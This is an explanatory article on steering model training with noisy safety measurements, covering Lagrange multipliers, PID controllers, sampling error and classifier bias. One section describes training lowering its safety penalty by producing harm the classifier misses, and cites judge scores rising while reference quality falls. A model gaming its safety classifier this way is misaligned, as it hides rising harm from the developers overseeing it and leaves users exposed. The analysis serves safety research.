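# Steering AI Training with Noisy Safety Measurements, and the Limits of Fast Reaction

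## How a safety measurement steers training

Constrained reinforcement learning methods train a model to do well at a task while keeping some unwanted behaviour below a stated level. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model (called a policy) produces behaviour and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts its parameters to make high-reward behaviour more common. The constrained version adds a second number, the cost, which counts unwanted events such as a simulated robot's collisions or a language model's responses that a classifier flags as unsafe. Throughout training, the software estimates the average cost and raises or lowers a penalty in response. This is a feedback loop like a car's cruise control, which measures speed and adjusts the throttle.

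A developer could instead set a fixed penalty weight by hand. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, tested this on six simulated robots with a limit of 25% on average motor torque. A weight of 0.1 held one robot, HalfCheetah, to 13.9%, but its reward fell to about zero. The same weight left another, Swimmer, at 32.8%. Even a weight of 100 left a third, Humanoid, at 30.5%. When the weight adjusted itself during training, Swimmer ended at 24% and HalfCheetah at 26.7%, both with far more reward than under any fixed weight that met the limit. The self-adjusting weight still left three of the six robots slightly over the limit.

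### The constrained problem and its multiplier

Write $J(\theta)$ for the expected reward of a model with parameters $\theta$, $J_C(\theta)$ for its expected cost, and $d$ for the limit. The constrained problem is

$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\theta)\le d .$$

Gradient methods cannot use a hard condition like this directly, so the standard approach folds it into a single expression, the Lagrangian:

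$$L(\theta,\lambda)=J(\theta)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\theta)-d\bigr),\qquad \lambda\ge 0 .$$

The weight $\lambda$ is the multiplier. Training maximises $L$ over $\theta$ and minimises it over $\lambda$. If the cost is above the limit, the bracket is positive, so minimising $L$ increases $\lambda$. If the cost is below the limit, $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of violation.

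The limit applies to an average. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought this method to language models trained on human feedback. It first states a stricter condition, that no response to any prompt be harmful, but replaces it with a limit on the expected cost because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee every response. A 2% limit therefore allows two in every hundred responses to be flagged, however harmful those two are.

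### Once round the loop

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a language model with a flag-rate limit of 2% and samples 400 responses per update. Eight flagged responses put the model exactly at the limit.

Suppose the classifier flags 12 of the 400 responses at some update. The safety measurement is 12/400, or 3%, which exceeds the 2% limit by a violation of 0.01. The controller multiplies the violation by a gain, say 10 (chosen for easy arithmetic), and raises the multiplier $\lambda$ by 0.1. Each response then receives its ordinary reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost, which is 1 if the response was flagged and 0 otherwise. With $\lambda=2$, a flagged response loses two points of reward. The model updates its parameters on these penalised rewards, generates 400 new responses, and the cycle repeats.

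Published work uses the same cycle with different numbers. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) applied it to simulated robots. It divided the whole penalised objective by $1+\lambda$ so that a large multiplier would not also make the parameter steps very large. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) applied the cycle to a model that answers questions about images, with only 32 responses per step and two limits of 10%, one on harmful help and one on refusals of legitimate requests.

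All of this assumes that raising the multiplier lowers the quantity being limited. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) states this assumption openly. It can fail for mundane reasons, as it did when Han trained with GRPO, a method that compares several responses to the same prompt and, in its standard form, divides their rewards by the group's standard deviation. On a harmful prompt, the penalised reward is $1-(1+\lambda)p$, where $p$ is the scored probability of harm, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor $1+\lambda$. The multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 with no effect on the model, and harm on held-out prompts was 10.2%, compared with 8.9% when training had no limit.

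### The multiplier as a running total

Written out, the ordinary multiplier update is

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda_k+K_I\,(\hat J_{C,k}-d)\bigr),$$

where $\hat J_{C,k}$ is the safety measurement at update $k$ and $K_I$ is the gain. As long as the multiplier stays above zero, applying this rule over and over gives the starting value plus $K_I$ times the sum of all violations so far. Engineers call a controller that acts on the accumulated error an integral controller, and Stooke and colleagues pointed out that the ordinary update is exactly that. Centorrino, Hoteit and colleagues (2026), in *SPPID*, give the full translation: the model under training is the plant (the thing under control), the violation is its measured output, and the multiplier is the control input.

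Under integral control, a positive multiplier stops changing only when the violation is zero. If the loop settles with a positive multiplier, it therefore settles on the limit, and nobody has to work out the correct penalty beforehand.

Strictly, it lies where the *measured* cost meets the limit. Han shows that if the scorer is off by a constant amount $b$, the loop settles with the true rate at $d-b$, provided the model can reach that rate. In Han's experiments, an untuned scorer gave an average refusal probability of 0.18 on benign requests where the labelled rate was 0.02. Against a limit of 0.10, this looked like a permanent violation, and the multiplier on refusals rose to between 1.5 and 3.0 although the model was refusing only about 2% of such requests. A systematic error like this is a bias, and a larger sample does not remove it.

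### Why it overshoots

A running total takes time to come back down. Suppose the flag rate in the running example starts at 4% and falls steadily to the 2% limit over 20 updates. The violations add up to about 0.2, so with a gain of 10 the multiplier rises by about 2. When the flag rate reaches the limit, the violation is zero but the multiplier is at its peak.

Now suppose holding the model at 2% takes a multiplier only one point above the starting value. The extra point keeps pushing the flag rate down until measurements below the limit remove it, which would take, for example, ten updates at 1%. After those updates the multiplier is right, but the flag rate is still below the limit, so the multiplier keeps falling. When the flag rate later rises back to the limit, the penalty is too small to hold it there. Sohrabi and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which the multiplier alternates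 between being too small to enforce the constraint and enforcing it well past the required level. In one of the robot runs that Stooke and colleagues plotted, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle out of step.

The mathematics is older than deep learning. In 1988 Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, studied the problem of minimising a function $f(x)$ subject to $g(x)=0$. Here $f$ corresponds to the negative of the reward and $g$ to the violation. In continuous time, the two update rules are

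$$\dot x=-\nabla f-\lambda\nabla g,\qquad \dot\lambda=\alpha\, g(x),$$

with $\alpha$ in the role of the gain. Differentiate the first rule, substitute the second for $\dot\lambda$, and the result is

$$\ddot x+A\,\dot x+\alpha\, g(x)\,\nabla g=0,\qquad A=\nabla^2 f+\lambda\nabla^2 g .$$

This is the equation of a mass on a spring with friction. The first term is inertia, which appears because the violation affects the model's position only by changing its *speed*. The last term is the spring, which pulls $x$ back towards the constraint. The matrix $A$ is the friction, and it comes from the curvature of the objective and the constraint. Platt and Barr proved that if the friction is positive in every direction and the motion stays bounded, the system settles on the constraint. They also noted that as the constraint gets stronger, oscillations appear and then speed up, and convergence takes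 longer.

The gain $\alpha$ multiplies the spring term but not the friction term, so a developer who raises it gets a stiffer spring with no extra damping.

Baelde (2026), in *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs*, works this out for a model with a single parameter. Let $\eta$ be the model's step size and $\alpha$ the multiplier's, let $a$ be the curvature of the reward, and let $c$ be the change in cost per unit change in the parameter. The loop oscillates when

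$$\frac{\alpha}{\eta}>\frac{a^2}{4c^2}.$$

Baelde also checked the default settings in three reference code libraries, and in all of them the multiplier's step size is more than 100 times the policy's. With $a$ and $c$ both set to 1, oscillation starts when this ratio exceeds one quarter. At the default ratio of 117 (step sizes 0.035 and 0.0003), Baelde's formulas imply swings that last about 1,900 updates each, with each swing about three quarters the size of the one before. These figures are only indicative because a real network has no single $a$ or $c$, but the estimate would have to be off by a very large factor for the defaults not to cause oscillation.

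### The case for a faster response

Baelde gives a practical reason for the fast defaults, which is that a slow multiplier lets the model break the limit for a long time before the penalty is large enough to affect it. The convergence proofs support a slow multiplier instead, which gives the model time to adapt to each penalty weight before the weight changes. Tessler and colleagues, for example, prove that their method reaches a solution within the limit on the assumption that the multiplier's step size becomes vanishingly small relative to the policy's.

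A robot learning in the real world can break something at any update, so it has to stay within the safety limit during training as well as at the end. Exceeding the limit temporarily matters less for a language model, because the samples flagged during training usually don't reach users. But if the flag rate is still swinging when training stops, the safety of the final model depends partly on when it stopped.

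Raising $K_I$ reduces the swings in cost. In the one-parameter model without friction, an error of a given size in the multiplier produces a cost swing proportional to $\sqrt{\eta/\alpha}$, so a larger gain makes the swings both smaller and faster. When Stooke and colleagues raised $K_I$ while training a simulated four-legged robot, the oscillations in cost shrank and eventually disappeared. In the same model, however, an error in the *cost* produces a multiplier swing proportional to $\sqrt{\alpha/\eta}$, which grows with the gain. In the robot simulations, the penalty swung between extremes at high gain, and reward fell.

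### Three terms

What the loop lacks is friction, and control engineering has had a standard way of supplying it for decades. The three-term or PID controller of Stooke and colleagues replaces the running total with

$$\lambda_k=\max\bigl(0,\;K_P\,e_k+K_I\,I_k+K_D\,D_k\bigr).$$

Here $e_k=\hat J_{C,k}-d$ is the current violation, $I_k=\max(0,\,I_{k-1}+e_k)$ is the accumulated violation, and $D_k=\max(0,\,\hat J_{C,k}-\hat J_{C,k-1})$ is the latest rise in the measurement. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives the ordinary method.

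The integral term finds the level of penalty that holds the model at the limit, and without it a steady violation can remain.

The proportional term depends only on the current violation and vanishes when the violation does. In the oscillator equation, a proportional term of strength $\beta$ changes the friction from $A$ to $A+\beta\,\nabla g\nabla g^{\top}$. The added matrix is positive semidefinite, so it can only add damping.

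The derivative term raises the penalty while the cost is rising, even if the cost is still below the limit, so it can prevent an overshoot. Stooke and colleagues made the term one-sided so that it would not resist a falling cost. They also warned that its predictive action may make the loop unstable.

In the running example, suppose the proportional, integral and derivative gains are 20, 10 and 20. The previous batch had ten flags, this one has twelve, and the accumulated violation, including this batch, is 0.15. The multiplier is 20 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.15 + 20 × 0.005 = 1.8. If the next batch has eight flags, the proportional and derivative terms fall to zero and the multiplier drops to 1.5. An integral-only controller would have set the multiplier to 1.5 for both batches.

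### Measurement noise and drift

Platt and Barr's equation treats the violation as known exactly, and so do the convergence proofs of Centorrino and colleagues for their own three-term scheme. In training, nobody knows it exactly. Let $p_k$ be the true flag rate at update $k$, meaning the share of responses the classifier would flag if the developer could sample without end. The safety measurement is then

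$$\hat J_{C,k}=p_k+n_k ,$$

where $n_k$ is measurement noise, the luck of which 400 responses came up. The true rate moves as well:

$$p_{k+1}=p_k+u_k+w_k ,$$

where $u_k$ is the change that the penalty brings about and $w_k$ is drift, a real change in the model's behaviour that the controller did not cause. The usual source of drift is the reward itself. As the model gets better at earning it, the pressure towards costly behaviour changes, and the penalty that was right a hundred updates ago may no longer be. For the cruise control, drift is a hill and measurement noise is a flickering speedometer.

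The best argument for reacting fast is drift, meaning that the system keeps changing as the policy changes. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) attributes the oscillations of existing methods to drift, because an integral-type multiplier lags behind these changes.

Measurement noise requires the reverse. A jump from eight flags to twelve can have two causes. If reward training has pushed the true rate up to 3%, later batches will average twelve flags until the penalty rises, and every update of delay prolongs the violation. If the true rate is still 2% and the batch was unlucky, later batches will average eight, and the penalty should have stayed where it was. The controller receives the same count in both cases. With the gains above, its proportional term adds 0.2 to the multiplier and its integral term adds 0.1. The 0.2 disappears after the next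 ordinary batch, but the 0.1 stays until a later batch has few enough flags to cancel it.

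## Why flag rates and sampled costs are noisy

Chance errors accumulate in the multiplier. *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces an update rule designed to limit this build-up. The harm these errors do depends on their size, which is easy to calculate in the simplest case.

Suppose every response answers a different prompt and the classifier never makes a mistake. Give a response a score of 1 if the classifier flags it and 0 if not. With a true flag rate of $p$, a single score has variance $p(1-p)$, and the average of $n$ independent scores has variance $p(1-p)/n$. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one:

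$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With a true flag rate of 2% and 400 responses, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points, about a third of the limit. A batch has eight flags on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8. The batch of twelve flags in the running example is therefore not unusual, because a model exactly at the limit produces twelve or more in about one batch out of nine.

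Because $n$ is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many samples, or 1,600 responses per update. Reducing it to a tenth of the limit takes 4,900. Han's experiments used 32 responses per step. If each response had counted as a yes or no, the standard error at the 10% limit would have been 5.3 points.

Comparing two versions of a model is harder still, since both measurements are noisy. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated that a 400-prompt test has an 18.7% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 3,700 prompts per model. The harm rates of successive versions in training usually differ by far less than a factor of two.

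### When a few episodes carry most of the cost

In robot training, the safety measurement is usually the average cost per episode (one complete attempt at the task). Its standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of episodes and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of cost across episodes. The average doesn't determine $\sigma$, so $\sigma$ can be very large.

Suppose the limit is an average cost of 30. Each episode has a 90% chance of costing 10 and a 10% chance of costing 210 because the robot gets stuck against an obstacle. The average is 30, but the standard deviation $\sigma$ is 60, so 20 episodes give a standard error of 13.4. About 12% of such batches contain no bad episode, and the measured cost is 10, a third of the limit. If costs were spread evenly between 20 and 40 instead, the average would be the same, but the standard error would be only 1.3.

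The average also doesn't show how bad the worst episodes are. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) measures the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes and calls a policy tail-safe only if that figure is within the limit. In the example, the figure is 210, seven times the limit. It is arguably better to control this figure than the overall average, but it's harder to measure because only two episodes in a batch of 20 count towards it.

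### Rare harms

The chance that a batch contains no flagged response is $(1-p)^n$. For batches of 400 it rises quickly as the harm gets rarer:

| True flag rate | Flags expected in 400 responses | Chance of no flag in 400 | Responses needed to cut that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | 0.03% | 149 |
| 1% | 4 | 1.8% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 2 | 13% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 67% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.04 | 96% | 29,956 |
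| 0.001% | 0.004 | 99.6% | 299,572 |

Kaur applied the same formula to eight public evaluation sets, the largest with 2,100 prompts. Seven are big enough to have a 95% chance of producing at least one harmful response if the harm rate is 1%, but none is big enough if the rate is 0.1%. A batch with no harmful responses still puts an upper bound on the rate. By the "rule of three", zero events in $n$ trials means the rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, which is 0.75% for 400 responses.

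That bound is no use for enforcing a limit of 0.1%. A single flag in 400 responses is a measured rate of 0.25%, so every measurement is either zero or at least two and a half times the limit. The measurements are right on average, but no single measurement can be close to a true rate near the limit. When a batch has no flagged responses, the penalty also has no effect, however large its multiplier.

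In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests and sampled 10,000 responses to each request. When Llama-3.1-8B always output its most likely next word, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74%. Some of that increase may be due to judge error, because a judge that wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000 on average would produce at least one false flag on 63% of requests.

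They use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They alter the model's internal activations so that it produces harmful responses more often, sample from the altered model, and weight each response to correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 500 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful response, each occurrence counts as 1/500. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 0.01%.

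For rates between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a different method, which splits the event into a series of more likely steps and multiplies their probabilities. Both methods look promising for testing a finished model. But a training loop would have to repeat the estimate for a model that changes at every update, and the alteration that works well for one version may work badly for a later one.

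### What more samples cannot fix

A larger batch reduces only some kinds of error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines* (2026) distinguishes the effect of the scoring method from error due to the choice of test items, prompt wordings and repeated runs. Averaging reduces the latter, but the effect of the scoring method stays the same however many responses the developer scores.

For a classifier, two numbers describe that effect. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of unsafe responses that it flags, and specificity, $q_0$, is the share of safe responses that it lets through. If $h$ is the share of responses that really are unsafe, the flag rate is

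$$p=q_1h+(1-q_0)(1-h)=(1-q_0)+(q_1+q_0-1)\,h .$$

A sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 would be good for a safety classifier. With those figures, a true harm rate of 2% gives a flag rate of 3.76%, and a true rate of 1% gives 2.88%. A model that never produced anything unsafe would still have a flag rate of 2%, entirely from false alarms. Any other model would exceed a 2% limit on the flag rate, and the multiplier would keep rising. A developer who wants a true rate of 2% has to set the limit at 3.76%.

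Even after the limit is moved, the loop responds less to real changes than it would with a perfect classifier. When the true rate falls by one point, the flag rate falls by only $q_1+q_0-1=0.88$ points, so the loop behaves as if every gain were 12% lower. False alarms also remain. Out of 15 flags in a batch of 400, about eight are on safe responses, and the penalty teaches the model to avoid those too.

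An imperfect classifier understates the prevalence of common harms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a crossover rate at which the bias switches from overstatement to understatement as prevalence rises. With the error rates above, the crossover is at one response in six.

Solving the equation for $h$ gives the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

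$$\hat h=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this correction to language models that grade other models' output. If the developer knows $q_0$ and $q_1$ exactly, the correction removes the bias but adds noise. In the example, the standard error of the flag rate is 0.95 points, and dividing by 0.88 raises it to 1.08. A perfect classifier would have a standard error of 0.70. Reducing the corrected error to 0.70 would take about 950 responses per update instead of 400.

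The developer has to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from human-labelled responses, and when the harm rate is low, a small error in the estimated specificity causes a large error in the corrected harm rate. If the true specificity is 0.98 but the developer believes it is 0.97, they will correct a flag rate of 3.76% to a harm rate of 0.87%, when the true rate is 2%. Measuring specificity with a standard error of half a percentage point takes nearly 800 labelled safe responses.

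*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a survey of security flaws in add-on packages for AI agents, shows how the error in a measured flag rate depends on the true rate. On 200 labelled packages, its classifier caught 52 of 63 vulnerable ones and passed 129 of 137 safe ones. In the full survey, it flagged 26.1% of packages, close to the corrected rate of 26.5%, because missed flaws and false alarms nearly cancelled. If only 2% of packages were vulnerable, the same classifier would flag 7.4%.

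### How large classifier errors are in practice

Published figures for safety classifiers are often much worse than 0.90 and 0.98. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) compared two cost models with human experts' verdicts on 1,000 responses from a model trained with Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF method. The Safe RLHF cost model passed only 94 of the responses, 86 of them correctly. The experts confirmed at least 714 as safe, so the cost model's specificity was at most 12%. When a classifier already flags nine responses in ten, its flag rate can't rise much if the model being measured gets worse.

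Pandit and colleagues built the competing cost model and drew the prompts from their own test set, which probably favors their model in the comparison. Even so, the experts judged 72 of the 786 responses it passed to be unsafe. The cost model therefore missed harm in 7.2% of all responses, on a prompt set that included deliberate attempts to get round safeguards.

Low sensitivity is harder to notice because it lowers the flag rate, which makes the model look safer. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that an automated judge monitoring customer-transaction agents caught only about a fifth of the known types of defect, and concludes that a flag rate of zero does not bound the true rate unless people check independently. Even if the developer knew that sensitivity was exactly 0.2 with no false alarms, zero flags in 400 responses would be compatible with a true harm rate of up to 3.7%.

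A single pair of error rates can also hide large differences between kinds of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were generally poor at spotting unsafe financial advice and better at spotting explicit content such as violence. If training made violent responses rarer and unsafe financial advice more common by the same amount, the flag rate would fall even though the harm rate stayed the same.

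### Shared prompts

The standard errors so far assume that responses are independent. Responses in a training batch often aren't, because methods such as GRPO sample several responses to each prompt, and some prompts lead to unsafe responses much more often than others.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from the choice of prompts and a part that comes from random variation between responses to the same prompt. For $N$ prompts with $K$ responses each, and a flag rate of $p_x$ on prompt $x$, the squared standard error is

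$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_x)}{N}+\frac{\mathrm{E}[\,p_x(1-p_x)\,]}{NK}.$$

Extra responses to the same prompts reduce only the second term. Suppose 4% of prompts draw a flagged response half the time and the rest never do, so the average is still 2%. With 400 different prompts, the standard error is 0.7 points, as before. With 50 prompts and eight responses to each, it is 1.5 points, and the 400 responses carry as much information as 90 independent ones. Collecting 4,000 responses to the same 50 prompts lowers the standard error only to 1.4 points.

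Reductions like this occur in real evaluations. In one analysis in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 670 graded responses came from 52 distinct prompts when paraphrases were counted as the same prompt.

If a developer uses the same prompts at every update, the error from the choice of prompts is about the same each time and mostly cancels when comparing one update with the next. Wang compared the training curves of two models learning to fix software bugs and found that the prompts contributed only about a sixth as much error to the comparison as the responses did. Fixed prompts are therefore good for measuring *changes* in the flag rate. However, the limit applies to the *level*, which stays wrong by roughly the same amount throughout. With fresh prompts at each update, this error varies between updates, so averaging over successive updates can reduce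 it.

### Old samples and learned cost estimates

Some methods reuse data from earlier versions of the model. In the earlier example of a flag rate falling from 4% to 2% over 20 updates, a batch from five updates ago gives a reading half a percentage point too high. The readings stay too high for as long as the trend continues, so their errors add up in the running total, whereas independent errors would partly cancel.

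*RBGA* (2026), a method for training dexterous robots, stores up to 1,000,000 steps of experience, starts learning once it has 500,000, and samples uniformly from the store. Many of the steps it learns from may therefore come from much older policies. But its penalty multiplier updates only after new episodes finish, so the multiplier can respond to current behaviour while the policy relies on cost estimates learned largely from past behaviour.

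Those estimates come from a cost critic, a neural network that predicts how much cost an action will lead to. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that the critic tends to underestimate cost when the data come from other policies, so its errors do not average out to zero. Choosing the action with the lowest estimated cost can also produce underestimates. If three actions each have a true cost of 10 and the critic's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2, the lowest estimate will be about 8.3 on average.

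*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) notes that such underestimates make a policy more likely to explore dangerous regions, and raises the estimated cost there. *Don't Trade Off Safety* trains several critics and uses their average plus a multiple of their disagreement. Both methods replace an optimistic bias with a deliberately cautious one, which is safer but rules out some acceptable behaviour.

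### When the classifier's errors change during training

A developer can correct a constant bias once, but a classifier's error rates depend on which model's output it is judging. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had one judge, Mistral Large, grade biology answers from two models. The quantity $q_1+q_0-1$, which was 0.88 in the example above, was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other, with a 95% interval for the second that included zero. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates gave an accuracy difference of −33 points, when the true difference was +4.8.

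Those were exam questions, but safety judges vary in the same way. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four of them with 6,642 human labels and found that accuracy depended on the model and the method of attack. The sample contained only responses that another judge had flagged, so the accuracy figures don't apply to ordinary training batches.

By step 1,000, the model is in effect a different model from the one at step 0, and the penalty can encourage unhelpful changes. Because the penalty falls on flagged responses, training can reduce it either by making the model safer or by leading it to produce harm that the classifier misses. Suppose the true harm rate doubles from 2% to 4% while the classifier's sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.45. The flag rate barely moves, from 3.76% to 3.72%, so the controller does not respond.

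Researchers have seen this kind of divergence in rewards. In a medical training run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training score kept rising, to 72%, while a reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), one judge's rating of the model rose from 1,808 to 1,972 over 140 steps, while the reference rating fell from 803 to 502. The divergence may be smaller with a safety classifier, because the multiplier stops rising once the measurement meets the limit, whereas a reward keeps pushing the model towards higher scores.

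A judge's scores don't always diverge from the truth. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked a judge against an answer key on all 25,600 responses in a training run. Over 100 steps, the judge's average score stayed between 4 and 6 points below the true accuracy. A control loop could correct for a bias that steady by shifting its limit. But the run was short, and correctness is easier to define than safety.

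One way to keep up with a changing model is to retrain the scorer. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that a reward model fitted to a model's early responses is generally the wrong fit for later ones, even with unlimited data. They refit it periodically, giving more weight to old responses that the current model would probably produce. On a summarisation test, this and two other changes raised the win rate from 59.6% to 71.7%. One of those changes, anchoring the model to a more recent version of itself, gave a win rate of 67.5% without any refitting, so refitting seems to account for the smaller part of the gain.

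The more direct check is to have people label fresh responses from the current model, but the same standard error applies to them. With 400 new labels, a 2% harm rate has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. That many labels would usually reveal a doubling to 4%, but they are far too few to reliably detect a rise to 2.5%.

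## What integral, proportional and derivative terms do with noise

When a classifier checks 400 responses from a model with a true flag rate of 2%, the measured flag rate has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. How much of that error reaches the multiplier depends on which controller term it passes through and on that term's gain.

### The noise in a single update

Suppose the model sits exactly at the limit, so that every measured violation is noise. Write $n_k$ for the noise at update $k$, and assume that the values at different updates are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The integral term adds $K_I n_k$ to the multiplier's running total, and the proportional term contributes $K_P n_k$. The derivative term contributes $K_D(n_k-n_{k-1})$. Variances of independent quantities add even under subtraction, so this difference has variance $2\sigma^2$. The standard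 deviations are therefore

$$\text{integral: } K_I\,\sigma,\qquad \text{proportional: } K_P\,\sigma,\qquad \text{derivative: } \sqrt{2}\,K_D\,\sigma .$$

These formulas leave out all clipping at zero, including the one-sided form of the derivative.

With $\sigma=0.7$ points, $K_I=0.01$ and $K_P=K_D=1$, one update's noise moves the integral term by 0.007, the proportional term by 0.7 and the derivative term by 0.99. (A gain of 1 per percentage point equals a gain of 100 in the running example, which wrote 1% as 0.01.) Stooke and colleagues also used a proportional gain 100 times the integral gain, with $K_P=1$ and $K_I=0.01$, in one of their main experiments.

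The errors also last for different lengths of time. A new proportional error replaces the old one at the next update. The derivative error returns once, at the next update, with its sign reversed, because the noisy measurement is then the previous one in the subtraction. The 0.007 error in the integral term remains until something cancels it.

The proportional and derivative terms both contain the same $n_k$, so their combined noise is $2n_k-n_{k-1}$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt5\,\sigma$, or 1.57. If their errors were independent, it would be 1.21. *Measurement noise filtering for PID controllers* (Romero Segovia, Hägglund and Åström, 2014) defines the noise gain as a ratio that compares fluctuations in the control signal with fluctuations in the filtered measurement. With no filter, the corresponding ratio here is $\sqrt5$, or about 2.2. In a factory, a noisy control signal wears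 out valves and other actuators, but here the signal is a multiplier, so its noise does harm only through its effect on training.

Sensor noise can affect the three terms very unequally, as a simulated heater in Kantor's course notebook on control shows. The temperature sensor is read every second and has random errors with a standard deviation of 2°C. The gains are 0.1 for the integral term, 2 for the proportional term and 10 for the derivative term, and heater power runs from 0 to 100%. By the formulas above, the noise moves the integral term by 0.2 percentage points of power per reading, the proportional term by 4 and the derivative term by 28. Holding the target of 50°C takes only about 50% power. Kantor deliberately chose a large derivative gain to demonstrate the noise problem.

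Kantor also points out that the problem gets worse as measurements get closer together, because the controller divides the same noise by a smaller time step. In training, a developer who updates the multiplier twice as often usually has half as many responses per update. The real change between updates halves while the noise in each measurement grows by a factor of 1.4, so the derivative term's noise-to-signal ratio rises by a factor of 2.8.

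That ratio is poor to begin with. In the running example, the flag rate fell from 4% to 2% over 20 updates, a real change of 0.1 points per update. The noise in a one-step difference is 0.99 points, about ten times as large. Comparing the current measurement with an older one helps, because the real change grows with the gap between them while the noise in the difference stays at 0.99 points. Over 15 updates, the gap that Stooke and colleagues chose, the real change is 1.5 points.

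### Fast and slow fluctuations

Any sequence of measurements is a mixture of waves, from fast ones that change sign at every update to slow ones that take hundreds of updates to complete a cycle. Independent noise contains all of them in equal strength. A wave with a cycle of $T$ updates has frequency $\omega=2\pi/T$, and taking a one-step difference multiplies its size by

$$\left|1-e^{-i\omega}\right| = 2\sin(\omega/2).$$

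The fastest possible wave has $T=2$. It alternates between +1 and −1, so successive values differ by 2, and the formula gives a factor of 2. For slow waves the factor is close to zero. The squared factor averages 2 over all frequencies, and the square root of that average is the $\sqrt2$ for the derivative term.

A running total does the opposite of a difference, so it *divides* each wave by the same factor. With the gains from above, a one-point wave in the measurement produces waves of these sizes in the three terms:

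| Updates per cycle | Integral ($K_I=0.01$) | Proportional ($K_P=1$) | Derivative ($K_D=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.006 |

The derivative term amplifies any fluctuation with a cycle shorter than six updates, which is unlikely to be a real trend in the model's behaviour. The oscillations a developer wants to remove are much slower. Baelde's formulas implied swings of about 1,900 updates each for common default settings. A one-point swing of that length moves the derivative term by at most 0.003, about 300 times less than the noise does. With unfiltered one-step differences, a derivative gain large enough to act on such a swing would make the multiplier mostly noise.

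With these gains, the integral term outweighs the proportional term only for cycles longer than about 630 updates. The controller therefore responds to slow changes mainly through the integral term and to all others mainly through the proportional term, which reacts the same way to real and chance changes.

### Does the integral term average noise or accumulate it?

Control engineers generally consider the integral term the least sensitive to noise. Control Engineering's *Fixing PID, Part 2* advises filtering the measurement most heavily for the derivative term and less for the proportional term. It says the integral term may need no filter, because integral action "itself serves as a filter". Machine learning papers often describe the same operation, integration, as a weakness. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) says that gradient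 updates of the multiplier "accumulate cost errors", and Liu, Hu and colleagues designed their update rule to limit such a build-up.

Both descriptions are right, but about different situations. First take the controller out of the loop, so that the model ignores the multiplier. After $k$ updates, the noise in the integral term is $K_I(n_1+\dots+n_k)$, with standard deviation

$$K_I\,\sigma\sqrt{k}.$$

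This is a random walk, so it grows without limit, but slowly. With the gains above, it reaches 0.07 after 100 updates and takes 10,000 updates to reach 0.7, the amount the proportional term passes on at every update.

The integral term can still detect a violation far too small to see in any one batch, because over $k$ updates a steady violation adds up in proportion to $k$, while the noise adds up in proportion to $\sqrt k$. Suppose the model is steadily 0.1 points over the limit and the typical noise in a single measurement is seven times that. After 49 updates, the accumulated violation equals the typical accumulated noise, and after 400 updates it is almost three times as large.

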